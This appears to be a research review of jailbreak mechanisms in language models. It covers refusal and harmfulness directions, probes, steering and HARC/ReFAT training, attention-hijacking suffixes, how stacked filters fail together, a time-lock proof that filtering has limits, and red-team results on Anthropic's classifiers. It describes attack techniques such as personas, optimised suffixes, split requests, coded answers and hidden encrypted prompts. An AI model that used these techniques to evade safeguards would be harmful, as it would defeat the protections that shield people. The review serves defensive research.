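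The researchers sent the prompts to five models with three to eight billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They trained probes to predict, from the activation at a prompt's last token, whether the model would give harmful help. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks, which can learn more complicated patterns. On new prompts that used attacks included in their training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% of the time for the other two.

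Kirch and colleagues tested probes on unfamiliar attacks by training them on nine of the ten most successful methods and holding out each method in turn. Accuracy on the held-out method was often worse than random guessing, and the average for a model was typically under 70%. The exception was the Mistral model, which had no explicit safety training. All kinds of probe did consistently better on it. The researchers conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt, though they accept that there might be a universal feature their probes can't find.

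A probe may fail on a new attack even if all the attacks share a mechanism. Success rates varied greatly between methods. On Qwen, the median method worked on 10% of requests and the best on more than 60%. A probe could therefore do well on familiar attacks by detecting the template and predicting its usual result, which would not work on templates absent from its training data. Balancing successes and failures across the whole dataset would not prevent this.

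The cut-off between predicted success and failure may also be wrong for a new attack. Suppose a probe gives familiar attacks an average score of 2 when they succeed and 0 when they fail, with the cut-off at 1. If a new attack adds 3 to every score, its successes average 5 and its failures 3. The probe would then predict success almost every time, even though successes still score higher than failures. AUROC would detect this shared signal better than accuracy because it measures how well the scores rank successes above failures, regardless of the cut-off.

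Some of the tests must also have been small. On Llama 3.2 3B, the best method succeeded on 14% of the requests, or 42 of 300. A balanced test of that method could contain at most 84 prompts, which gives a standard error of about five percentage points. The other nine methods had fewer successes. Mistral provided the most successes to learn from, and this might explain its better results just as well as its lack of safety training does.

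### How both results can be true

Ball and colleagues tested whether a common intervention can restore refusal across different jailbreaks, while Kirch and colleagues tested whether a common signal predicts when jailbreaks succeed. The same intervention could work across jailbreaks even if no common signal predicts their success.

In the toy model that refuses when two numbers add up to more than 5, suppose the first number now stands for recognition of harm and the second for a separate push towards refusal. Attack A lowers only the first number, and attack B lowers only the second.

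| Prompt | Numbers | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | (4, 4) | 8 | Refuses |
| Attack A, failed | (2, 4) | 6 | Refuses |
| Attack A, successful | (0, 4) | 4 | Answers |
| Attack B, failed | (4, 2) | 6 | Refuses |
| Attack B, successful | (4, 0) | 4 | Answers |

A probe trained on attack A learns that a first number near zero means success. Under attack B that number is always 4, so the probe predicts failure every time and is right only half the time in a balanced test. But the jailbreak vector from successful cases of attack A does transfer to attack B. That vector is (−4, 0), and subtracting it from a successful case of attack B gives (8, 0), which sums to 8, so the model refuses.

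This reconciliation is an inference, because neither team ran the other's test on its own models. It also simplifies the probe experiment, in which each probe was trained on nine attacks. A probe trained on both A and B could learn to use the sum, but it would still fail on a tenth attack that changed something the other nine had not changed.

Kirch and colleagues' steering results offer some support. They used their probes, trained only on the attack dataset, to edit activations while the models answered a separate set of 100 plain harmful requests. Edits guided by a small neural network nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers in one direction, and in the other they reduced it more than a brief round of safety training did. So a feature can give good control over refusal and still be a poor predictor for unfamiliar attacks.

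Differences between the models may explain the disagreement, since attacks may look more alike in models with weaker safeguards, such as Vicuna and the Mistral model. Differences between the attacks are a less likely explanation, because the best method on each of Kirch and colleagues' five models was a persona, an encyclopedia format or a forced opening, and Ball and colleagues had made vectors for all three.

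### Registering harm without refusing

The toy model treats recognising harm and refusing as separate quantities. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence for this split in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn.

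When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request were closer to those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the prompt they were closer to those for harmless requests that it accepted. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. Activations therefore seem to track whether the request is harmful at the first point and how the model will respond at the second. The directions computed at these points had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, according to the team's conference slides.

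In a longer write-up, the team considers another possibility, that the activations at the second point also represent harm but the model has misjudged these requests. To distinguish between the two explanations, they added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

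The opposite results are good evidence that the directions do different things. They are weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment of harm unchanged, because that direction may just make words such as "No" more likely. For a harmful request in the slides, adding it also made the model answer "No", which was wrong. In a discussion with readers, one of the researchers accepted that the direction may work by producing words of refusal rather than a decision to refuse.

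The team then examined jailbreaks that used optimised suffixes, persuasion or prompt templates. All three types reduced the refusal signal overall, but for some jailbreaks the harmfulness signal remained strong, which means they stopped the model from refusing without hiding the harm.

This complicates an earlier result from Ball and colleagues. They found that most effective jailbreaks weakened a harmfulness direction, but the size of the drop did not match how often an attack worked. On Qwen, one persona attack succeeded 97% of the time with a relatively small drop. On Vicuna 13B, hiding the request among poetry tasks caused one of the largest drops but succeeded only 33% of the time. They computed the direction at the closing tag of the request, where activations are closely related to refusal, so part of the drop may have been a loss of refusal rather than of harm recognition. When they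 averaged over the whole request instead, the results were similar but mostly weaker.

If the harmfulness signal remains after an attack, a filter can use it. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard, which checks whether a request's activation is closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. It identified 75% of the persuasion attacks that had succeeded against Qwen2 as harmful, while Llama Guard 3, a separate filter model, identified 17.8%. Across different kinds of jailbreak, it performed as well as Llama Guard 3 or better, according to the conference abstract. Latent Guard also kept working after the researchers retrained the models to accept harmful requests.

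Latent Guard missed a quarter of the persuasion attacks on Qwen2. It also depends on the harmfulness signal, which an attacker could try to suppress. An optimised attack has already defeated Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe.

### Three attacks that leave different traces

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the same two directions to compare three attacks: a persona attack, one in which another language model rewrites the request, and one that hides the request in a programming task. It also measured harmfulness and refusal during the answer, using activations averaged over the first 32 tokens. The table shows the results for a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

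| Prompt | Harmfulness signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Strong | Strong | Both strong when the answer is harmful |
| Persona attack | Strong | Suppressed | Both strong |
| Rewritten request | Suppressed | Active | Both strong |
| Programming task | Near zero | Near zero | Both moderate |

The researchers got harmful answers to the plain requests by ablating the refusal direction. The persona attack resembles B in the toy model and the rewriting attack resembles A, since each weakens one signal and leaves the other. The programming attack weakens both signals, so its prompts look much like harmless ones.

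The rewriting attack is hard to explain by the refusal direction alone, because the refusal signal was active before the answer began and the model still gave harmful help. Either refusal also requires the model to recognize harm, or this measurement, taken from a single late layer, misses something that controls the response.

The pattern is less clear in Qwen 2.5 7B. The programming attack again looked harmless before the answer, but Chua and colleagues describe the rewriting attack as moderate to high on both signals in one analysis and negative for harmfulness in another. The rewriting attack may act differently on the two models, or the result may depend on how the researchers measured it.

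In both models, activations contained a harmfulness signal once a harmful answer was under way, even if they had not at the end of the request. This agrees with the evidence in *Any-Depth Alignment* that the signal is still present partway through an answer. The finding is less surprising than a model recognizing a disguised request, because the harmful content is now in the text itself. The return of the refusal signal is harder to interpret because, in one late layer of Qwen, the harmfulness and refusal directions for answers had a cosine similarity of 0.69, so a strong reading on one would largely imply a strong reading on the other.

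### Training recognition and refusal together

If an attack suppresses one signal but not the other, training a model to activate them together might let the surviving signal trigger refusal. Chua and colleagues designed HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, to do this. Let p_harm be the cosine similarity between an activation and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the similarity with the refusal direction. For a harmful request, the training penalty is

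max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

If a request has p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = −0.1, the first term is zero and the second is 0.6, so training pushes the refusal signal up. For harmless requests, the penalty is positive whenever either similarity is above zero. Similar penalties apply during the answer. Two other parts of training teach the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original.

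The test prompts were not in the training data. A language model scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the average so that 0 is the safest result and 1 the most harmful. Their "attack success rate" is this rescaled average, not the share of attacks that worked. The table compares each original model with versions trained on the same data, either with ordinary refusal training or with HARC.

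| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, original | Refusal training | HARC | Qwen 2.5 7B, original | Refusal training | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Persuasion | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Nested fiction | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Programming task | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Average of the four attacks | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
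| Harmless requests refused | 11% | 24% | 4% | 9% | 34% | 3% |

HARC cut the average score by a factor of 4.67 on Llama and 4.75 on Qwen. Ordinary refusal training also helped considerably, but it made both models refuse far more harmless requests. With HARC, both models refused fewer harmless requests than before on this test, so a general increase in caution can't explain the improvement. General ability stayed about the same.

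The penalties on the two directions accounted for only part of the gain, about 30% of the total reduction in average score on Llama and half on Qwen. Chua and colleagues also trained versions with some components removed and tested them on three of the attacks, leaving out nested fiction. On Llama, training without the penalties lowered the average score from 0.492 to 0.233, and training with them lowered it to 0.120. On Qwen, the score fell from 0.631 to 0.400 without the penalties and to 0.173 with them.

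Recognition during the answer may matter less than the explanation implies. Applying the penalties only before the answer gave an average of 0.120 on Llama, the same as the full method, and 0.147 on Qwen, slightly better than the full method. With the full method, the models refused fewer harmless requests, but on Llama the difference was only about one request in 250.

The programming attack resisted HARC, as we would expect if the method can only strengthen a signal that is already there. It also resisted HARC on larger models. HARC brought the other three attacks' scores below 0.01 on Llama 3.1 70B and below 0.1 on Qwen 2.5 72B, but the programming attack still scored 0.24 and 0.44. Before training, the programming attack had also scored much higher on these models than on the small ones. Larger models are probably better at carrying out the disguised task, which fits the capability threshold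 that Maple and colleagues described.

These results suggest that one repair can work against several attacks, with at least one exception. The main test of four attacks did not include the persona attack, the clearest example of a model recognizing harm without refusing. HARC did move the persona attack's activations close to those of plain harmful requests, but a change in activations is weaker evidence than a change in answers. The researchers also did not try adaptive attacks, and retraining the model on about 160 harmful examples undid the protection.

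### Suffixes that dominate attention

Measurements at the end of a prompt show that refusal has weakened, but not how the attack weakened it. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) traced the effect of optimised suffixes through the model's attention. The main experiments used about 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, with further tests on Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B.

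The suffixes worked mainly by influencing the last few tokens before the answer. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to those tokens, almost all the attacks failed. When they copied the attention output at those tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, most of the failed attacks succeeded.

The researchers also measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the attention output just before the answer. Optimised suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including a hand-written jailbreak, while the harmful request's contribution nearly disappeared in later layers. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to contribute more. Suppressing the suffixes' contribution at least halved the attacks' success, with little loss of the model's usefulness.

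In some of their tests, Ben-Tov and colleagues began the model's reply with an agreeable opening. For most suffixes, blocking the same attention link still made more than 60% of the successful attacks fail. The suffixes must therefore do more than get the model past its first few words, which helps to explain why Qi and colleagues' repair still let many suffix attacks through.

Extreme dominance seems specific to optimised suffixes, since the hand-written jailbreak worked without it. Even so, Ball and colleagues could stop hand-written attacks with a vector derived from suffixes, and suffixes with vectors derived from hand-written attacks. Most likely, these attacks begin differently but have similar effects by the time the model starts to answer.

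### What successful attacks have in common

He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, looked for similar effects across seven attack methods and five models. They trained probes to distinguish harmful prompts from safe ones, and identified the model components that make words of agreement or refusal more likely. Jailbreaks moved the activations of harmful prompts towards those of safe ones, strengthened the components that favour agreement and weakened those that favour refusal. The size of the shift in activations correlated strongly with the changes in both sets of components across methods and models.

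He and colleagues infer that jailbreaks cause the model to misclassify harmful requests as safe, but their probe may detect whether the model will refuse as well as whether the request is harmful. This is because models usually refuse the plain harmful prompts used to train the probe and answer the safe ones. An attack that only suppressed refusal could therefore produce the same probe result as one that disguised the request. Zhao and colleagues separate these possibilities better by comparing two points in the prompt.

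The changes in components also result partly from the attacks succeeding, since any attack that gets a model to agree must make agreement more likely than refusal, however it works. Finding the same components at work in seven attacks shows that the attacks converge near the output, but not that they get there through the same earlier steps.

### One mechanism, a few or many

These experiments favour a few mechanisms over a single one or many unrelated ones. Vectors from one type of jailbreak stop nearly all the others, which should not happen if the mechanisms were unrelated, although unrelated mechanisms would explain why the probes fail on new attacks. A single mechanism would explain this transfer, but it is hard to reconcile with attacks that suppress refusal while harm recognition remains, or with the finding that a repair for three attacks largely fails against a programming attack.

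The number of mechanisms is much less certain. Chua and colleagues sorted attacks by two signals, each of which can be strong or weak. This allows four patterns, one of which is that of a plain harmful request, and they found the other three. Two attacks with the same pattern could still work in different ways. For example, a persona and an optimised suffix might both reduce refusal without hiding the harm, but do so through different mechanisms. The method also can't detect a mechanism that acts on anything other than these two signals.

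The answer may also not hold for current models. Most of the models in these studies have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the Vicuna, MPT, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models date from 2023 and 2024. They answer without first reasoning at length, and some had little safety training. Winninger found that larger Qwen3 models mostly kept refusing after one direction was removed, which suggests that newer models may have more than one control to disable. Testing whether a common control still exists would require repeating the experiments with vectors and HARC on newer models, with the same attacks in both.

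## Whether filters and layered safeguards fail together

Most of the experiments so far tested attacks on a model's own refusals. A jailbreak that disables refusal may still fail against a commercial product, because a filter can block the prompt or the answer. A filter adds less protection when it fails in the same cases as the model's refusals and the other filters.

Filters differ in what they examine. The simplest compute statistics of the text, such as the probability a language model assigns to a run of tokens. A low probability can reveal a meaningless suffix. Classifier models assess a prompt's meaning. Probes read the protected model's activations, as Latent Guard does. Output checks examine the answer, alone or with the prompt.

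Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *DoubtProbe* that a trained classifier may miss attacks unlike those in its training data. A language model that judges a prompt's intent has a different weakness, because it must interpret text that an attacker wrote to mislead a language model. Developers stack filters so that one might catch what another misses, but this works only if the filters fail on different inputs.

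### Three measures of joint failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed found that security researchers often recommend stacking but had not measured whether any two safeguards fail together. They separate three questions:

- Can an attacker who writes a new prompt for each safeguard get the same harmful requests past all of them?
- Do two safeguards fail on the same prompt?
- How often does an attack on the whole stack succeed?

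Different safeguards can fail on different prompts. For example, a fluent prompt may pass a filter that looks for improbable text but be caught by a classifier that another prompt would get past.

The researchers put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, one at a time, and attacked each version with 100 harmful requests in three runs. The main attack was an evolutionary search that combined fluent framing sentences and adapted to each safeguard. In a second attack, another language model rewrote the prompt after reading Vicuna's replies. The table gives the percentage of attempts that obtained harmful help.

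| Safeguard | What it does | Evolutionary search | Rewriting attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74 | 22 |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks improbable runs of text | 72 | 24 |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks text with odd surface features | 74 | 24 |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations halfway through the model | 73 | 21 |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activations near the start | 75 | 21 |
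| Priming prompt | Adds instructions that encourage refusal | 75 | 7 |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65 | 19 |
| Guard model | Classifies prompts and answers | 3 | 19 |

The guard model stopped nearly all of the evolutionary search's attacks, and the aggregator had a modest effect. The other five defenses left the success rate within the margin of error for an undefended model.

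### Separate attacks on the same requests

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared three runs of the evolutionary search on undefended Vicuna to see how much failures overlap without any safeguard. The failure correlation between runs averaged 0.620, so overlap between two safeguards would suggest a shared weakness only if their correlation were higher than that.

No pair clearly exceeded the control. Among the 15 pairs that exclude the guard model, correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five were above the control's 0.620, but the highest exceeded it by only 0.026, and the control's three estimates varied by more than that, from 0.564 to 0.658. When the researchers used a person's labels for several hundred answers, most of them hard to judge, no pair exceeded the control.

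Most of the overlap came from differences in difficulty, and controlling for them removed 71% of the average correlation among these pairs. But the researchers measured difficulty by how often undefended Vicuna gave harmful help, so the correction also removes the effect of any Vicuna weakness that all seven versions inherit. They acknowledge that testing for such a common cause would require changing the protected model while keeping the safeguards fixed.

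The comparison with the control is also limited evidence about whether filters share blind spots. Five of the six safeguards in these pairs barely affected the attack, so comparing two of them is much like comparing two runs on an undefended model, and their correlation should be close to 0.620 whatever their blind spots. The guard model did affect the attack, but it failed so rarely that its correlations with the others were all 0.11 or less. Testing whether two good filters share blind spots requires filters that work well but still fail often enough to compare, and this experiment had no such pair.

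### One prompt for every safeguard

The team then gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts, 100 from each search. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, so the answers were always Vicuna's own and the two safeguards had a failure correlation of exactly 1. Two filters that block some prompts but miss the same ones would also have a correlation of 1. The token-anomaly statistic blocked seven prompts, the middle-layer probe 30 and the guard model 786.

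A high block count can be just as misleading. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the other model in the study, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts. The remaining failures still correlated at 0.965 with those of the undefended model, because almost none of the prompts the probe blocked would have succeeded without it.

On Vicuna, the middle-layer probe stopped none of the prompts optimised against it, despite its AUROC of 0.93. The early-layer probe did poorly even in ordinary tests. It separated two collections of harmless prompts (AUROC 0.87) better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones (0.64), so it had apparently learned to recognise topic or style more than harm.

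### The assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked several combinations of safeguards. The table compares the measured success rates with predictions based on the share of requests that got past every safeguard in the combination when each was tested separately. All figures are percentages for Vicuna.

| Stack | Strongest member alone | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 3 | 2 | 2 |
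| Six, without the guard model | 65 | 47 | 57 |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 72 | 65 | 72 |
| Both probes | 73 | 67 | 75 |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 73 | 67 | 76 |
| Token-anomaly statistic and aggregator | 65 | 59 | 66 |

If the six safeguards failed independently, multiplying their success rates would predict about 14%, but the measured rate was 57%. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone.

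The researchers attribute the gap between predicted and measured rates to interactions between safeguards, but randomness in the attack could explain much of it. One run on undefended Vicuna succeeds on 74% of requests. If two runs correlate at 0.62, the share of requests on which both succeed is

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore have a predicted rate of 67% and a measured rate of 74%. That seven-point gap is close to the seven to nine points for the four pairs. The practical warning still holds, because separate tests overstated the safety of every stack except the full one.

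Harmless requests give clearer evidence of interaction, because they involve no search. When the researchers tested the seven safeguards separately, 60 of 100 harmless requests went unanswered with at least one of them. With all seven in place, 83 went unanswered, including 23 that no single safeguard had stopped. The priming prompt and the aggregator both change how the model answers, and together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. On a separate collection of 400 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake, all seven safeguards together left 398 unanswered, and a product that refuses almost everything will also have a low attack success rate.

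### A different attack changes the ranking

The guard model let through 3% of attempts from the evolutionary search but 19% from the rewriting attack, even though the rewriting attack typically tried only 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the evolutionary search. The rewriting attack reworded each request until the guard model classified it as harmless. The guard model gave little protection against this attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that 81% of the attempts failed, but 78% failed with no safeguard.

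The priming prompt, by contrast, did nothing against the evolutionary search but cut the rewriting attack's success from 22% to 7%. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt that carried a fixed optimised suffix and none of the fluent prompts. These safeguards fail against different kinds of attack, which is a reason to combine them, but an attacker who knows which safeguards are in use can still look for a method that none of them handles well.

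The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat were less informative. Without a safeguard, the evolutionary search succeeded on only about 15% of requests, and the three control correlations ranged from 0.171 to 0.504, too wide a spread for a useful comparison. Controlling for difficulty removed 34% of the association instead of 71%. Without the guard model, the stack of six let through 6.3% of attempts, compared with a predicted 1.3%.

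The study is good evidence that combining weak safeguards can give much less protection than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. But both target models date from 2023 and have seven billion parameters, so the study can't establish how strongly the failures of filters around a current commercial model are correlated.

### Filters that understand less than the model

Some weaknesses arise because a filter is separate from the model it protects. A company has to run its filters on all traffic, so it has a reason to use much smaller models for them. The larger model may then decode a request that the filter can't. This resembles mismatched generalisation, except that one system can read the request and another has to block it. Filters from different developers could share this weakness even if they had no training data in common.

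A filter may also receive only part of the exchange. Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds of attack that defeated an earlier Anthropic system, which had one filter for prompts and another for answers. Some attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. Others got the model to answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the prompt. Together, these techniques could defeat both filters in one exchange, because neither filter had the information it needed. The filters failed together because of how the developer divided the work between them, and this would happen even if they had learned from entirely different data.

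Such attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 scored 74% on a test of difficult science questions, but 32% and 49% under two attacks of this kind. The difference between the two attacks concerned the researchers because it suggests attackers could find versions that reduce the model's performance less.

Yin and colleagues combined two checks meant to cover different weaknesses. One judges the prompt's meaning directly. The other converts the prompt into a structured summary, reconstructs the request from the summary alone, and looks for lost information, which may reveal a request hidden in pieces. With Qwen2.5-72B running the checks, attack success fell from 29.3% to 10.0% on a collection of varied jailbreaks and from 15.2% to 0.1% on attacks disguised as code. The defence wrongly blocked about 2% of harmless requests. Because both checks rely on the same language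 model, a prompt that this model misunderstands could defeat both.

### A cryptographic limit on filtering

Improving a filter can't always make it understand prompts as well as the model does. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from ordinary ones.

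The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. The answer is

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret primes, p and q. The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut, replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, let n = 5 × 7 = 35, r = 2 and t = 5. The solver squares five times and gets 11. The creator divides 2⁵ = 32 by 4 × 6 = 24, gets a remainder of 8, and finds that 2⁸ = 256 also leaves 11 when divided by 35. With very large numbers, the creator needs relatively few steps, while the solver has to work through every squaring.

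In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's answer as the key, then uses a language model to hide the puzzle and the encrypted request in a prompt. The model normally uses random numbers to choose among plausible next words. The attacker replaces those numbers with the hidden text, which looks equally random, so the prompt is indistinguishable from an ordinary one. The target model recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle and answers the request. A filter that runs much faster than the target model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle.

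The theorem assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, that ordinary prompts vary enough to hide the material, and that the filter lacks full access to the model's internals. More importantly, the researchers designed the model to look for hidden puzzles, so they show that filtering fails for some possible models, not that it fails for a typical one. They call this behaviour contrived but say weaknesses that once seemed artificial have led to real attacks, including a theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016.

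Some other results from Ball, Gluch and colleagues apply to more powerful filters. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, even a filter with far more computing time fails. For output filters, they construct a model and a definition of harm such that no efficient filter can recognise the harmful answers, even if it runs for longer than the model. This matters most when the harm is hard to judge from the text, as with a complicated business plan that quietly disadvantages some customers. They acknowledge that an output filter is easy to build if anyone can easily recognise a harmful answer.

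The theorem about prompts does not rule out probes that read the model's activations after it has decoded the request. A probe may therefore catch requests that a small external filter cannot decode, although it can fail in other ways, as the probes on Vicuna did.

### How Anthropic's classifiers have fared

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow and block. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Participants in a public contest found one universal jailbreak. The filters also raised computing costs by 23.7%.

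Cunningham and colleagues later compared four systems by paying people to attack them. The testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the table, an attack counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Relative filter cost (%) | Ordinary traffic refused (%) |
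|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and filter combined | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The last system had the lowest rate of serious attacks, but the counts are small. At the separate filters' rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions changed partway through. In the contest, no attack on either of the last two systems got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Outside the contest, expert testers did find universal jailbreaks for the system that combined a low-compute filter with a stronger one,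 using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

These two-stage systems exist mainly to save money. The stronger filter examines only what the cheaper one flags, so an attack succeeds if either stage misses it, whereas in an ordinary stack it must get past every filter. If each stage missed 20% of attacks, 36% would get through if the misses were independent, but only 20% if both stages missed the same attacks. Overlapping failures therefore make this design safer. Anthropic limits the risk from the first stage by setting it to flag far more than the second will block.

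Averaging the scores of two filters is a better test of whether they complement each other. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, a probe and a small external classifier together let through fewer attacks than two external classifiers. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other, even though all the filters were trained on essentially the same exchanges. This suggests that the probe, which reads the model's activations, gets information that the text alone would not provide. However, none of the attackers had been trying to defeat the combination, and an attack adapted to it might find weaknesses that both filters share.

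Anthropic has since used classifiers to protect more capable models. In Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, separate AI systems detect misuse and stop the main model from responding. When they detect a cybersecurity request that should be blocked, Anthropic sends it to the less capable Opus 4.8 instead. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* describes a public contest with about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they found two that worked only on particular tasks.

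Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, which led to the US government's restrictions that month. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks this technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attack that only slightly misleads the classifier still won't reach dangerous material. According to the company, less capable models could reproduce everything in the Amazon report, so the bypass had reached only these probably harmless requests.

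A wide margin doesn't require the developer to predict each attack, but it also blocks legitimate work. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce mistakes, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable. The company reported fewer mistaken blocks than at Fable 5's launch and no evidence of a jailbreak rated critical, the highest level on its own severity scale.

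*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (June 2026), an outside test, used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies. FAR.AI's test, which found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, did not include such attacks. Government testers have had more success with custom attacks on earlier models, finding a range of vulnerabilities in the classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before and after release.

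Like FAR.AI's test, these mostly measure whole products, so they don't show how strongly failures in different layers are correlated. Calculating that would require a record of how each layer handles the same prompts on its own. Anthropic could collect such records, but outsiders who see only the final answer cannot.

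## What each answer implies for defence

Developers have to build safeguards before anyone knows how many mechanisms cause jailbreaks. The number affects what they should build, because a repair that would protect many models if there are few mechanisms might protect only one model if there are many.

### If most failures share one mechanism

If most attacks suppress the same internal signal, a developer should train the model to refuse without that signal. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) tried this with the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had identified.

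Their evidence for a shared mechanism comes from four kinds of attack on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B: optimised suffixes, prompts rewritten by another language model, an evolutionary search and hand-written templates. On average, successful attacks of every kind moved activations away from the refusal direction. When the researchers reset the component along that direction to its usual value for plain harmful requests, most of the attacks stopped working. But the reset might also stop an attack that disabled refusal in some other way, as might subtracting the vectors that Ball and colleagues used.

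Their training method, ReFAT, simulates the suppression instead of searching for prompts that cause it. While the model learns to refuse a harmful request x, the researchers remove the refusal direction from its activations with probability p. Training then minimises

−p · log P(refusal | x, direction removed) − (1 − p) · log P(refusal | x)

so the model has to find other signs of harm. Training also changes the model's internals, so the researchers recompute the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They include helpful answers to harmless requests, some of which sound dangerous. After training, the model runs normally, with nothing removed.

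The table gives attack success rates in percent. The "noise training" column shows results for an earlier method that trains the model against worst-case noise in its input vectors and does not use the refusal direction.

| Model and attack | Original | Refusal training | Noise training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, average of four attacks | 16.6 | 16.5 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, direction removed | 53.3 | 50.8 | 36.5 | 10.4 |
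| Mistral 7B, average of four attacks | 70.9 | 41.6 | 27.0 | 18.4 |
| Mistral 7B, direction removed | 85.6 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B, average of four attacks | 34.8 | 26.5 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 7B, direction removed | 92.8 | 44.2 | 64.4 | 18.8 |

ReFAT had the lowest average on every model, and it barely increased refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama and Gemma answered about as many of these as before, while the share Mistral answered fell from 92.4% to 88.4%.

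However, noise training gave most of the same protection against prompt attacks, even though removing the direction still easily broke the noise-trained models. A model can therefore resist these attacks without learning another way to refuse. ReFAT's clearest advantages are that it resists removal of the direction, which matters mainly for models that anyone can download and edit, and that it takes less computation. Each training step needs 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 11 of each for noise training.

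Yu and colleagues also argue that removing the direction is close to the worst change an attacker could make to the activations, but they compared it with only 99 random changes per prompt, and a random change in thousands of dimensions is rarely close to the worst.

Some suffixes still jailbroke the retrained Llama model, often by making it answer in another language or in informal English. The researchers had computed the refusal direction from standard English instructions, and they suggest using more varied instructions.

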